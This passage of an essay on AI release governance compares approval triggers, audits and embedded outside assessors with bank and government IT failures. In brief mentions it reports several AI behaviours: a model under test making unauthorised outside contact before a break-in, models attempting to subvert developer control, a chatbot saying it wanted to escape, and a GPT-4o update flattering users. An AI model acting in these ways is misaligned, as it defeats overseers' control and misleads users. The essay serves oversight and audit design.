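An approval is based on the model and its surroundings at the time of review, so it can become outdated. Federal IT projects are reviewed on a schedule and again when costs pass a set limit, and AI companies have begun to use similar triggers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its model reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The integration trigger is important because a company can make a model more dangerous without retraining it, for example by connecting it to laboratory equipment.

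One of Anthropic's triggers is unusually easy to apply. The company's next Risk Report must cover any internal model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever staff think of the model's abilities. It should be fairly clear whether thousands of copies of a model are doing research unsupervised, whereas people can disagree about whether a model is "significantly" riskier than the last one.

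Approval should also be required after incidents. Suppose OpenAI had had a rule that any unauthorised contact between a model under test and the outside world stops the test until a named executive approves restarting it. That rule would have applied in late May, weeks before the break-in. Such a rule is easy to write with hindsight, and it would sometimes stop a test over a harmless download. But the people who received the two warnings had to decide for themselves whether the matter was serious, and with a fixed rule they would not have had to.

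If improvement triggers approval, it has to be measured from the last reviewed version. For example, a company might require review for any update that improves its model by more than 10% on a test of dangerous skills, but update the model weekly, improving it by 2% each time. No update would trigger a review, yet after 26 weeks the model would be 67% better on the test (1.02^26 ≈ 1.67). If the company compared each version with the last reviewed one, the fifth update would trigger a review.

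Anthropic's 2024 policy used a cumulative measure of this kind. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months because frequent evaluations were taking teams' time away from more thorough tests and better evaluation methods. This is a good reason to prefer a few well-chosen triggers to frequent scheduled reviews.

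### How a monthly committee keeps up

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A committee that meets once a month is badly suited to frequent updates. An update finished on a random day waits an average of 15 days for the next meeting, and a team that produces one a week will bring four or five to each meeting. As DORA found with software, slow approval encourages larger batches, in which problems are harder to find.

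The committee could set limits on updates instead of approving each one. It would review a major version thoroughly, then let staff change it without further approval as long as the tools and users stay the same, the safeguards still pass their tests, and the model's dangerous capabilities stay within a set margin of the reviewed version's. Many IT departments handle routine changes this way. Of 50 updates a year, perhaps four would exceed the limits and go to the committee, which would have time to review them properly.

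Automated tests, such as those OpenAI has built, can check whether an update is within the limits, but they can't detect a danger that nobody wrote a test for. The company should therefore fully examine some routine updates, chosen at random so that teams can't prepare.

For the four large updates, the committee should meet when the evidence is ready, even if that means an extra meeting. The time from OpenAI's first suspicion about Astra to its release would have fitted between two monthly meetings. If a company makes billions of dollars from a launch, its executives can spend an afternoon considering it. The company shouldn't let an urgent update go ahead without approval just because the next meeting is three weeks away.

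Stopping work has to be much faster than approving it. Under OpenAI's August rules, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, before these rules, on-call staff looked at an alert and let the evaluation continue.

This will cause needless pauses, but they may cost much less than an incident that nobody stops. If a needless pause costs $1 million and such an incident costs $200 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5%. The monitoring is expensive too, and OpenAI reports that its new security requirements have caused great cost and delay to research. Some of that research is on safety, so the company moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

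### When a company can learn after launch

Software companies often release a product, see what breaks and fix it. This is acceptable for an AI model when a fault does limited damage each day, the company will notice it quickly, and restoring the old version ends the problem. Suppose an update makes a model worse at processing invoices, which costs customers $50,000 a day. If the company reverses the update after a week, the loss is $350,000. The company can compensate the customers, and a month of review before the release might have cost everyone more.

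Astra's release included some learning of this kind. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt legitimate work at first, including defensive cybersecurity work, and planned to adjust them based on the results. These interruptions are annoying and may delay some useful repairs, but they are errors on the side of caution, and the company will hear about them from the people affected.

Loosening the safeguards afterwards is a different decision, even if the company bases it on the same data. A thousand complaints about wrongly blocked requests are evidence that a filter is too strict for those users, but they provide no information about the attackers it also stopped, who are unlikely to complain. Before relaxing a filter against biological weapons, a company should therefore test the weaker version against skilled people trying to defeat it and get the same approval it would need for a new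 release.

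## What can an audit establish?

Suppose an AI company has spent a year using a good set of gates, with vetoes for the right people and a fast way to stop work. To find out whether these measures help, its directors could ask whether staff followed the rules, whether the process would catch a dangerous model, or whether the company's releases turned out well. An auditor would need different evidence for each question.

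The answers can also conflict. At the bank, auditors might find that the investment review board approved every stage of the new payments system on time, that it relied on the supplier's unchecked progress figures, and that transfers now fail half as often as before. The bank followed its rules, but its process was weak and it was lucky to get a good system. Directors who asked only about the transfers would not learn that the process was weak.

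### Performance audits

Auditors of US government programmes follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), usually called the Yellow Book. The latest revision applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

A performance audit can address any of the directors' three questions. According to the Air Force Audit Agency's *Performance/Operational Audits*, auditors evaluate evidence against stated criteria, such as specific requirements or defined business practices. They may examine a programme's effectiveness, economy and efficiency, internal controls or compliance with rules. They may also analyse what might happen in the future.

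What an audit can establish depends as much on the criteria as on the evidence. An auditor can easily check whether a project's cost has risen more than 10% above plan. Checking whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", as OpenAI's rule requires, or whether a marginal risk analysis played a "major" role in a decision at Anthropic is much harder. With rules like these, even to check only compliance, an auditor has to judge the risk itself.

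Judging results is harder still. In GAO's *Performance Audit Discussion* (2021), a programme is effective when it achieves its intended results, and an audit of effectiveness seeks to establish cause and effect. If failed transfers fell by half after the bank switched systems, the new system may be the reason, or the bank may have dropped an unreliable partner in the same month. To find out which, an auditor could compare branches that switched early with those that switched late.

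### Testing a control

A control is a safeguard against a fault, such as a rule that no programmer may change the payments system without a colleague's approval. An IT auditor first considers the control's design. If programmers can choose their most junior colleague as the approver, the rule won't stop many bad changes even when everyone obeys it.

The auditor then checks whether the control operates. The auditor takes a list of the year's changes from the system's own records, because a list from the programmers might omit changes they made without approval. The auditor picks 60 at random, checks that each has an approval dated before the change, and may also try to make a harmless change without approval. If all 60 had prior approval, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the year's changes lacked it. With a sample of 300 and no exceptions, that figure falls to about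 1%.

Under the evidence rules in GAO's *Requirements*, auditors may ask managers to confirm in writing that their information is accurate and complete. But how much auditors test also depends on how well the organisation controls that information, and they may test more if they find evidence that conflicts with it.

The same methods work on many of an AI company's safeguards. For most of a year, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. The filters might well have passed a design review, but an auditor who sent forbidden test requests through every route to the model, including those platforms, should have found the gap quickly.

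### Thirty releases without a disaster

It is tempting to judge a release process by its results, as the bank judges its payments system. This works poorly when the feared event is rare. If each release carries the same independent risk r of a disaster, the chance of n releases without one is (1 − r)^n. The highest risk that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

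r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 releases:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A company with 30 releases and no disasters has shown only that its risk of disaster is probably below about 10% per release. To show that the risk is probably below 1%, it would need 299 releases without a disaster, which would take about 25 years at one a month.

IT boards don't have this problem because IT projects fail often. If 30% of an agency's projects normally fail, the chance of 30 successes in a row is about one in 44,000, so such a record would be strong evidence that the agency had improved.

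A clean record also does little to distinguish a careful AI company from a careless one. Suppose the careful company has a 0.01% risk of disaster per release and the careless one has a 1% risk. The chance of getting through 30 releases without a disaster is 99.7% for the first and 74% for the second. If an auditor starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to be either, 30 clean releases should raise their confidence that it is the careful one from 50% to only 57%.

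Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that every release carries the same risk. The thirtieth model may be able to do things that the first 29 could not, in which case their safe releases provide little evidence about its risk. The auditor would also struggle to show that the approval process prevented a disaster, since there may have been none simply because nobody competent tried to cause one.

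### Evidence, assumptions and near misses

An auditor of catastrophic risk has to examine what happens before a disaster, including the evidence behind past approvals. The auditor can rerun a sample of the tests, confirm that the company released the same model it tested, and look for unfavourable results that never reached the approvers.

The auditor can also test the assumptions in a safety case, such as whether two safeguards fail independently. To test a monitoring system, the auditor can plant 300 examples of bad behaviour. If the system catches all of them, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such cases, although it may do worse against a kind of behaviour that nobody thought to plant. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had METR stress-test its monitoring.

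Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a company has had six near misses in 30 releases, and one near miss in 50 would normally become a disaster. That suggests a disaster risk of about 0.4% per release, which is far more informative than "below 10%". But the auditor should state that the one in 50 is a guess.

The count also depends on how hard the company looks. Anthropic found its four cases of unauthorised access only by searching old transcripts, and a company that had never searched would have reported none. An auditor should therefore examine how the company searched before counting the cases it found, and then ask what ended each near miss. It is reassuring if a safeguard worked as planned, but not if the model happened to run out of time.

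### The three lines

Most large financial firms divide responsibility for risk using the Institute of Internal Auditors' "three lines" model. In an AI company, the first line would be the research and product teams, which build the models and are responsible for managing the risk. The second line would be specialists who advise and challenge them, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The third would be internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board.

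The IIA revised its statement on the Three Lines Model in July 2026, keeping the core structure and adding more on accountability and independence (Mims 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* notes that a head of audit who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards to protect the audit team's independence. These safeguards will matter at AI companies, where the few people who can test a monitoring system probably helped to build it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases and makes judgement calls on what the policy means, could not also audit those decisions.

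Schuett made the main case for internal audit at AI developers in 2023, arguing that auditors could identify risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance. These findings are encouraging, but they are correlations, and fraud is far more common than catastrophe, so the studies can't show that audit prevents catastrophes.

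Schuett also warns that internal audit slows work down, that its value depends on whether the individual auditors can spot a bad practice, and that senior managers can capture it. Reporting to the board helps prevent capture, but less so if the chief executive still sets the auditors' budget.

### Scope, staffing, frequency and access

The December 2025 design study by Gomez and colleagues covers how a company might set up such a team. An audit could cover the model (whether its dangerous-capability tests reflect what it can do), the systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response), or governance (who can approve or override a release). Audits of the model are the most direct, but they cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date the fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. They also don't protect against theft of the model.

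Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and most durable kind, since governance structures rarely change. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the durability rating looks optimistic. Anthropic revised its policy so often in 2026 that an audit from February could have described rules that no longer applied by July.

The study favours a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The company can then restrict its most sensitive information to a few people and still gain some credibility from the outsiders. Audits can range from yearly to continuous, and the study recommends different schedules for different parts of the company.

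An auditor's access can be limited to policies and organisation charts, or extend to internal reports, then to staff interviews and incident records, and finally to logs and code. Deeper access supports firmer conclusions but raises the risk of a leak, which the company can reduce with time limits or a secure reading room. An auditor who sees only policies and charts can confirm that a rule exists, but normally needs the logs to find out whether it works.

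### How long an outside audit lasts

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety claims. They define four levels of assurance. The first is roughly the best of current practice. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more access and rely less on the company's own statements. Only at the fourth level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So for now, even a very good audit depends to some extent on trusting the company.

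Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. This is a good idea because a company can easily keep quoting an outdated finding. For example, if an auditor approved a model's safeguards assuming the model had no internet access, the approval would end when someone connected it to the internet.

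Auditors usually depend financially on the companies they audit. To limit this, the paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry.

### Anthropic's two outside reviews

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would not assess whether a Risk Report was right. The reviewer could check that both executives approved the report, that the board received the internal comments, and that the company published an analysis within 30 days when it had to.

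Checking whether a company followed its procedures is still useful. GAO needed a similar check to discover that federal agencies were skipping reviews the law required. But a company can follow every procedure and still base its conclusion on weak evidence. A review of procedure might not have flagged Anthropic's reliance in February on a small staff survey.

The external review of Risk Reports is supposed to fill this gap. Reviewers assess whether a report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They receive every section, with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. They also judge whether Anthropic removed too much from the public version.

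The independence rules are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers also must not have close personal relationships with Anthropic staff. The company should avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with AI companies, which could exclude much of a small field. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

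Reviewers publish their findings and may criticise the company's conduct towards them, though they can't disclose confidential information. Their judgement does not bind Anthropic.

This review is compulsory only if the trust requests it or if two conditions hold: the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded meets its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. The chief executive can't block a finding that the second condition holds, because the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each make it alone. The first condition depends on Anthropic's own assessment, which is one of the things a reviewer ought to check. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment, and reviewers have already published work on its reports when neither condition applied, so the rule may matter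 less than the company's willingness to be reviewed.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Companies have kept considerable control over what outside testers publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its public post. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies, and each approved which of its confidential information METR could disclose. METR disclosed these terms, so readers know that information may have been left out.

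Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, and on 16 November OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first group.

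Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire's researchers study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, though such work can still be worthwhile.

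The terms for two of the four arrangements are public in some detail, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares these two with the others.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, as Schuett proposes | Potentially everything | Employees who report to the board | To the board |
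| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | Not specified in the policy | Third party that Anthropic commissions | Not specified in the policy |
| Anthropic's external review of Risk Reports | Every section, with legal redactions only | No financial interest; trust approves the choice | Public, without confidential details |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Outside organisation under a non-disclosure agreement | Public, after OpenAI's approval |
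| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | No payment; OpenAI approves the staff | Public, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models; full version to a board committee |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | May explain publicly how limits affected its work | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential information |

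Some of these terms are good. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It reports its full findings to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, as a third line would, and can take complaints there too.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to accept, because a model can do serious harm before release. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from careless remarks but also gives it some control over the evidence, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

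Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This delay is normal for software flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit. It needs a fixed deadline, because without one a company could hold back the findings until after the launch by continuing to work on a fix.

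### The dispute over access

Critics objected at once that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

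OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Transluce expects a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

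The reply is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it doesn't explain why the company promised more two months earlier. If EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) is right, OpenAI and an assessor have since disagreed about the scope as well. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, reportedly said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

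The lack of Slack access may be the most important restriction. A decision like the one to let OpenAI's evaluation continue before the Hugging Face break-in would probably appear in messages between colleagues long before an auditor could find it in a formal document.

Narrow access also limits what an assessor can conclude. Apollo is checking several claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single attempt in the records it sees would disprove that claim, so even limited access is useful. But finding no attempts would not confirm it. If one training run in ten contained an attempt, an assessor who examined one run at random would have a 90% chance of finding none.

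OpenAI could improve those odds by choosing the runs it considers most dangerous, but before the Hugging Face break-in it misjudged which activities were dangerous. Assessors should therefore choose at least some of what they examine, including activities the company thinks are safe.

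## Does an approval body hold when a launch date presses?

Auditors can spend months reviewing a decision that approvers had to make in a few days, often after the launch date had been announced. The best records of such decisions come from IT, where official investigators have interviewed the people involved and read their emails. Accounts of the AI cases come from company statements, court testimony and employees who spoke to reporters, so outsiders know less about what the approvers saw and asked.

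### TSB's five approvals

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems that belonged to its former parent, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which the Sabadell subsidiary SABIS would build and run. TSB would move most customers over one weekend, with no practical way to move them back.

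TSB's board and several executive committees oversaw the move, with help from a risk team, internal auditors and outside consultants, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which explained why the regulator was fining the bank. TSB also proved able to delay the move. In September 2017 it gave up its target date of 5 November, admitting that it had set the date on very little information and had used it to make people work faster. But almost a month before it had finished the new plan, it told the public that the move would slip only to early 2018.

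The new platform used two data centres at once, so that customers would keep their service if one failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use. In the last weeks SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB's IT staff agreed informally. They didn't think this was a risk, so they didn't record the decision or escalate it.

In April 2018 TSB's board considered a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead. In it, the heads of the business functions said they were ready, and the risk and internal audit teams gave their opinions. SABIS had also sent a letter expressing confidence, based partly on confirmations from its own suppliers. The confirmations contained caveats, and TSB didn't check whether SABIS had examined them critically. The final report on the tests arrived the afternoon before the board met.

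TSB approved the move in five steps between 10 and 22 April. In the first, the board approved a notice to Lloyds that committed TSB to leaving by migration. This was a week before the tests ended and eight days before the board considered the memo. The bank could still have stopped at the later steps, but it was unlikely to notice the missing test then because nobody had identified it as a risk.

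TSB hired the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. Credit Strategy quotes the firm's finding that the directors asked "a number of pertinent questions" but missed some common-sense ones. Williams (2019) reports that the firm also criticised the bank's IT chief for an "ill-judged" assessment that TSB was ready, and that the chairman disputed some of the findings. Better questions would have helped, but directors will struggle to find a problem that their own IT chief doesn't recognise.

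The failure locked up to 1.9 million customers out of online banking, some for several weeks, and cost TSB £330 million, according to *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019). Errors in how the two data centres worked together caused some of the trouble, and the test TSB dropped might have found them. In 2022 regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

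### HealthCare.gov and the delay nobody proposed

HealthCare.gov is the US government's website for buying health insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, was due to open it on 1 October 2013. The fullest account is *HealthCare.gov* (2016) by the health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, which interviewed 86 people.

CMS leaders and project managers received 18 detailed written warnings in the two years to July 2013. But one consultancy's reports went only to technical staff, and McKinsey's recommendations went only to senior officials, so neither group saw both. Bad news also became so common that it stopped alarming people. Technical staff began to avoid reporting more of it, partly because they were busy and partly because they believed they would succeed in the end.

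About a month before the opening, CMS asked for a live demonstration of the insurance application. The contractor showed snapshots of the software instead. It later gave two successful live demonstrations, but these could only show that the system worked for one user. CMS never completed a test of the whole system together.

Its leaders held no formal discussion of delay. Some staff and contractors thought the law required the website to open on 1 October, but it required only that insurance coverage begin by 1 January. Others feared a delay would help opponents repeal the law. The contractor assumed CMS would refuse more time because the White House had publicly committed to the date, so it didn't ask. Yet CMS had postponed an earlier website, for Medicare's drug plans, several times and opened it three weeks late.

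The project did have one real gate, because a senior official has to sign an authorisation accepting the security risk before a federal computer system can operate. On 24 September CMS's chief information security officer objected that security testing was incomplete. The agency's CIO would normally have signed, but CMS decided that someone more senior should. Three days later the head of the agency signed a six-month authorisation on condition that staff finish the testing after launch. Moving the decision up made it clearer who was responsible, but it also gave the decision to someone who probably had more to lose from a delay.

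HealthCare.gov began to fail within two hours of opening, and only six people chose a plan on the first day. CMS and its contractors had it working for large numbers of users within two months, and 5.4 million people had chosen plans by the end of the first enrolment period. One CMS official had described the launch itself as a test, with repairs to follow. That was a bad plan for the website, but people could still get insurance a few weeks later. If someone gets instructions for making a pathogen from a released AI model, fixing the model afterwards can't take them back.

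### Launches that went round the reviewers

TSB's directors and the head of CMS at least made a decision, but some AI launches apparently never reached the people who were supposed to review them.

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models before release. But Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account based on a book by the reporter Keach Hagey. If that is right, the reviewers had no chance to question the test or refuse it.

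OpenAI's directors didn't hear about the India test from Altman either. In the winter of 2022, he told them that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the India test was one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

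The test also seems to have produced a useful warning. Fortune (2023) reports that users in India apparently encountered the troubled chatbot months before it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from its search engine. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, says OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. Microsoft controlled the launch and went ahead anyway, at first with a limited set of users.

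In 2026 a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one (Mendocino Voice, 2026). Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch, according to Sarkari Forms. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the central dispute was about OpenAI's move away from being a non-profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the review took place.

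Google considered its reviewers' objections before launching its Bard chatbot in March 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that members of the review team had judged Bard unready because it could cause harm, and that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, had overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch. In both accounts, people responsible for finding harms objected, people with broader responsibilities made the decision, and the launch went ahead. The same thing had happened at CMS. Escalating a dispute can get it a fresh look, but the senior people who decide it have often promised the launch date themselves.

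### GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date set by its leaders. Staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests began. One person told the paper that the company had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

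A week may have been enough to run the tests, but it left little time to investigate a surprising result. The party invitations would have made it embarrassing to refuse approval, but they don't prove that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result. No catastrophe followed, but a model of that generation probably wouldn't have caused one even untested.

The better-documented case is an April 2025 update to the same model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company approved a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The approvers had three main kinds of evidence. Automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of people given the new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who had talked to the model thought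 it felt slightly off.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because users had responded well. Its approval process had no test for flattery, and it used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block a launch. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, knew by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

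People like flattery, so the good A/B result made it slightly more likely that the update was too flattering. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates are too flattering, and that users favour 80 of those 100 and 540 of the other 900. Of the 620 updates that users favour, 80 are too flattering, which is 13%, compared with 10% of all updates. Now suppose that testers object to half of the updates that are too flattering and a tenth of the rest. Of the 94 updates that users favour but testers object to, 40 are too flattering, which is 43%. On these invented figures, the testers' vague unease deserved much more weight than the users' approval.

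Accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI reports that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag flattery, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A *New York Times* investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up a channel to discuss the problem. The Decoder adds that management approved the release to prioritise engagement. If the reporters are right, the approvers overrode a specific warning, which is harder to excuse than misjudging a vague one.

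OpenAI later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user figures look good. The promise is an improvement, but it leaves open how many testers must object and who decides whether their objection is serious.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

At both CMS and TSB, many people each knew part of the problem. OpenAI may have moved closer to dividing knowledge this way in 2026. In August it disputed a *Financial Times* report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI had given the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company called this streamlining before a stock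 market listing, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report, and Constantin acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

Much of this dispute seems to be about what counts as a team. Neither side denies that OpenAI has divided the work by subject. A cyber specialist who works alongside the people building the model may hear about a new ability sooner, but dividing the work this way also makes it easier to miss a danger that spans two subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to interfere with AI research. Similarly, at TSB, every business function declared itself ready while the second data centre went untested.

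OpenAI addresses this worry by having everyone report to Jain. That is better than the arrangement at CMS, which had no clear project leader, if Jain has time to assemble the evidence and can take it to the approvers. OpenAI has also had trouble handling warnings from staff lower down. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

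### What recurs under pressure

| Launch | Launch date set before the tests were complete? | Assurance the approvers relied on | Agreed reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSB, April 2018 | Yes | Supplier's letter and internal statements of readiness | A testing plan, from which staff departed |
| HealthCare.gov, October 2013 | Yes | Demonstrations and staff optimism | Security rules, which allowed a temporary approval |
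| GPT-4 test in India | Not known | None, since nobody asked the reviewers | Review before release, which Microsoft reportedly skipped |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes, reportedly | Results of about a week of tests | Capability thresholds |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No fixed date reported | User reactions that favoured flattery | None for flattery |

Deadlines help get work done, and TSB might never have finished without one. But when the work is due to be finished and approved on the same date, any delay shortens testing, which comes last. TSB and CMS both ran fewer tests for this reason, and the team testing GPT-4o in 2024 had less time.

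The April 2025 update shows that approvers can give in to pressure even without a deadline. A product's popularity creates much the same pressure, because someone has to explain why the company is withholding something users like.

A written reason to refuse would have helped most at TSB. If the board had decided in October 2017 that the bank would not migrate until it had tested both data centres together, IT staff who thought the test unnecessary would have had to ask the board to drop it. Such a rule can work even if nobody recognises the danger at the time, but somebody has to think of the right test in advance. Nobody at OpenAI had added a test for flattery.

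Approvers also need to know what evidence supports an assurance. Part of the letter from SABIS described what SABIS and its suppliers expected to happen. Directors could have asked which tests each supplier had finished, which it had failed, and who outside the supplier had seen the results. An AI company's approvers could ask the same questions of a team that says its safeguards are ready.

### Why it gets harder to stop near the end

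Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a failing course of action. Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed IT auditors for *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000) and estimated that 30% to 40% of IT projects showed some escalation. Of the four explanations they compared, the pull of a goal that seems close best distinguished escalating projects from the others, ahead of people's wish to justify their earlier decisions. The auditors knew how the projects had turned out, which may have biased their judgement, but the finding fits well with HealthCare.gov, where staff kept hoping that the next fix would be enough.

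The other cases fit less well. TSB postponed its move when the work was badly behind, and OpenAI took only days to reverse the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Keil mainly studies projects that keep absorbing money, whereas an AI company can finish a model on time and still be wrong to release it.

Escalation is sometimes rational, though, which is a problem for approval near a launch. A board that correctly ignores the money already spent will approve almost anything that is nearly finished. Before work starts, the benefits agency's $10 million claims system is worth funding only if it has a better than 50% chance of saving $20 million. Once the agency has spent $9 million, finishing costs only $1 million more, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%.

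The same calculation applies to a frontier developer. Suppose training a model costs $400 million, releasing it would earn $500 million, and the release could again cause $1 trillion of harm. Before training, the company expects to gain $100 million, so even a company that counted everyone's losses should go ahead only if the chance of the harm is below 0.01%. After training, the $400 million is already spent and the company stands to gain $500 million from release, so the same calculation allows a risk of up to 0.05%. The company would accept five times as much danger to outsiders because it had already spent its own money. A fixed limit on the risk wouldn't rise after the money was spent, which is a good reason to set one before training starts.

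### The refusals nobody hears about

All these cases either went wrong or drew a complaint. When approvers send a model back for another month of tests, usually nobody investigates and no employee complains, so outsiders rarely learn of it.

To compare approval bodies, we need to know how many bad proposals each one saw as well as how many public failures followed. Suppose one company's approvers see ten bad launches in a year and stop eight, while another's see two and stop neither. Both companies have two public failures, though the first has a good approval body and the second has a useless one.

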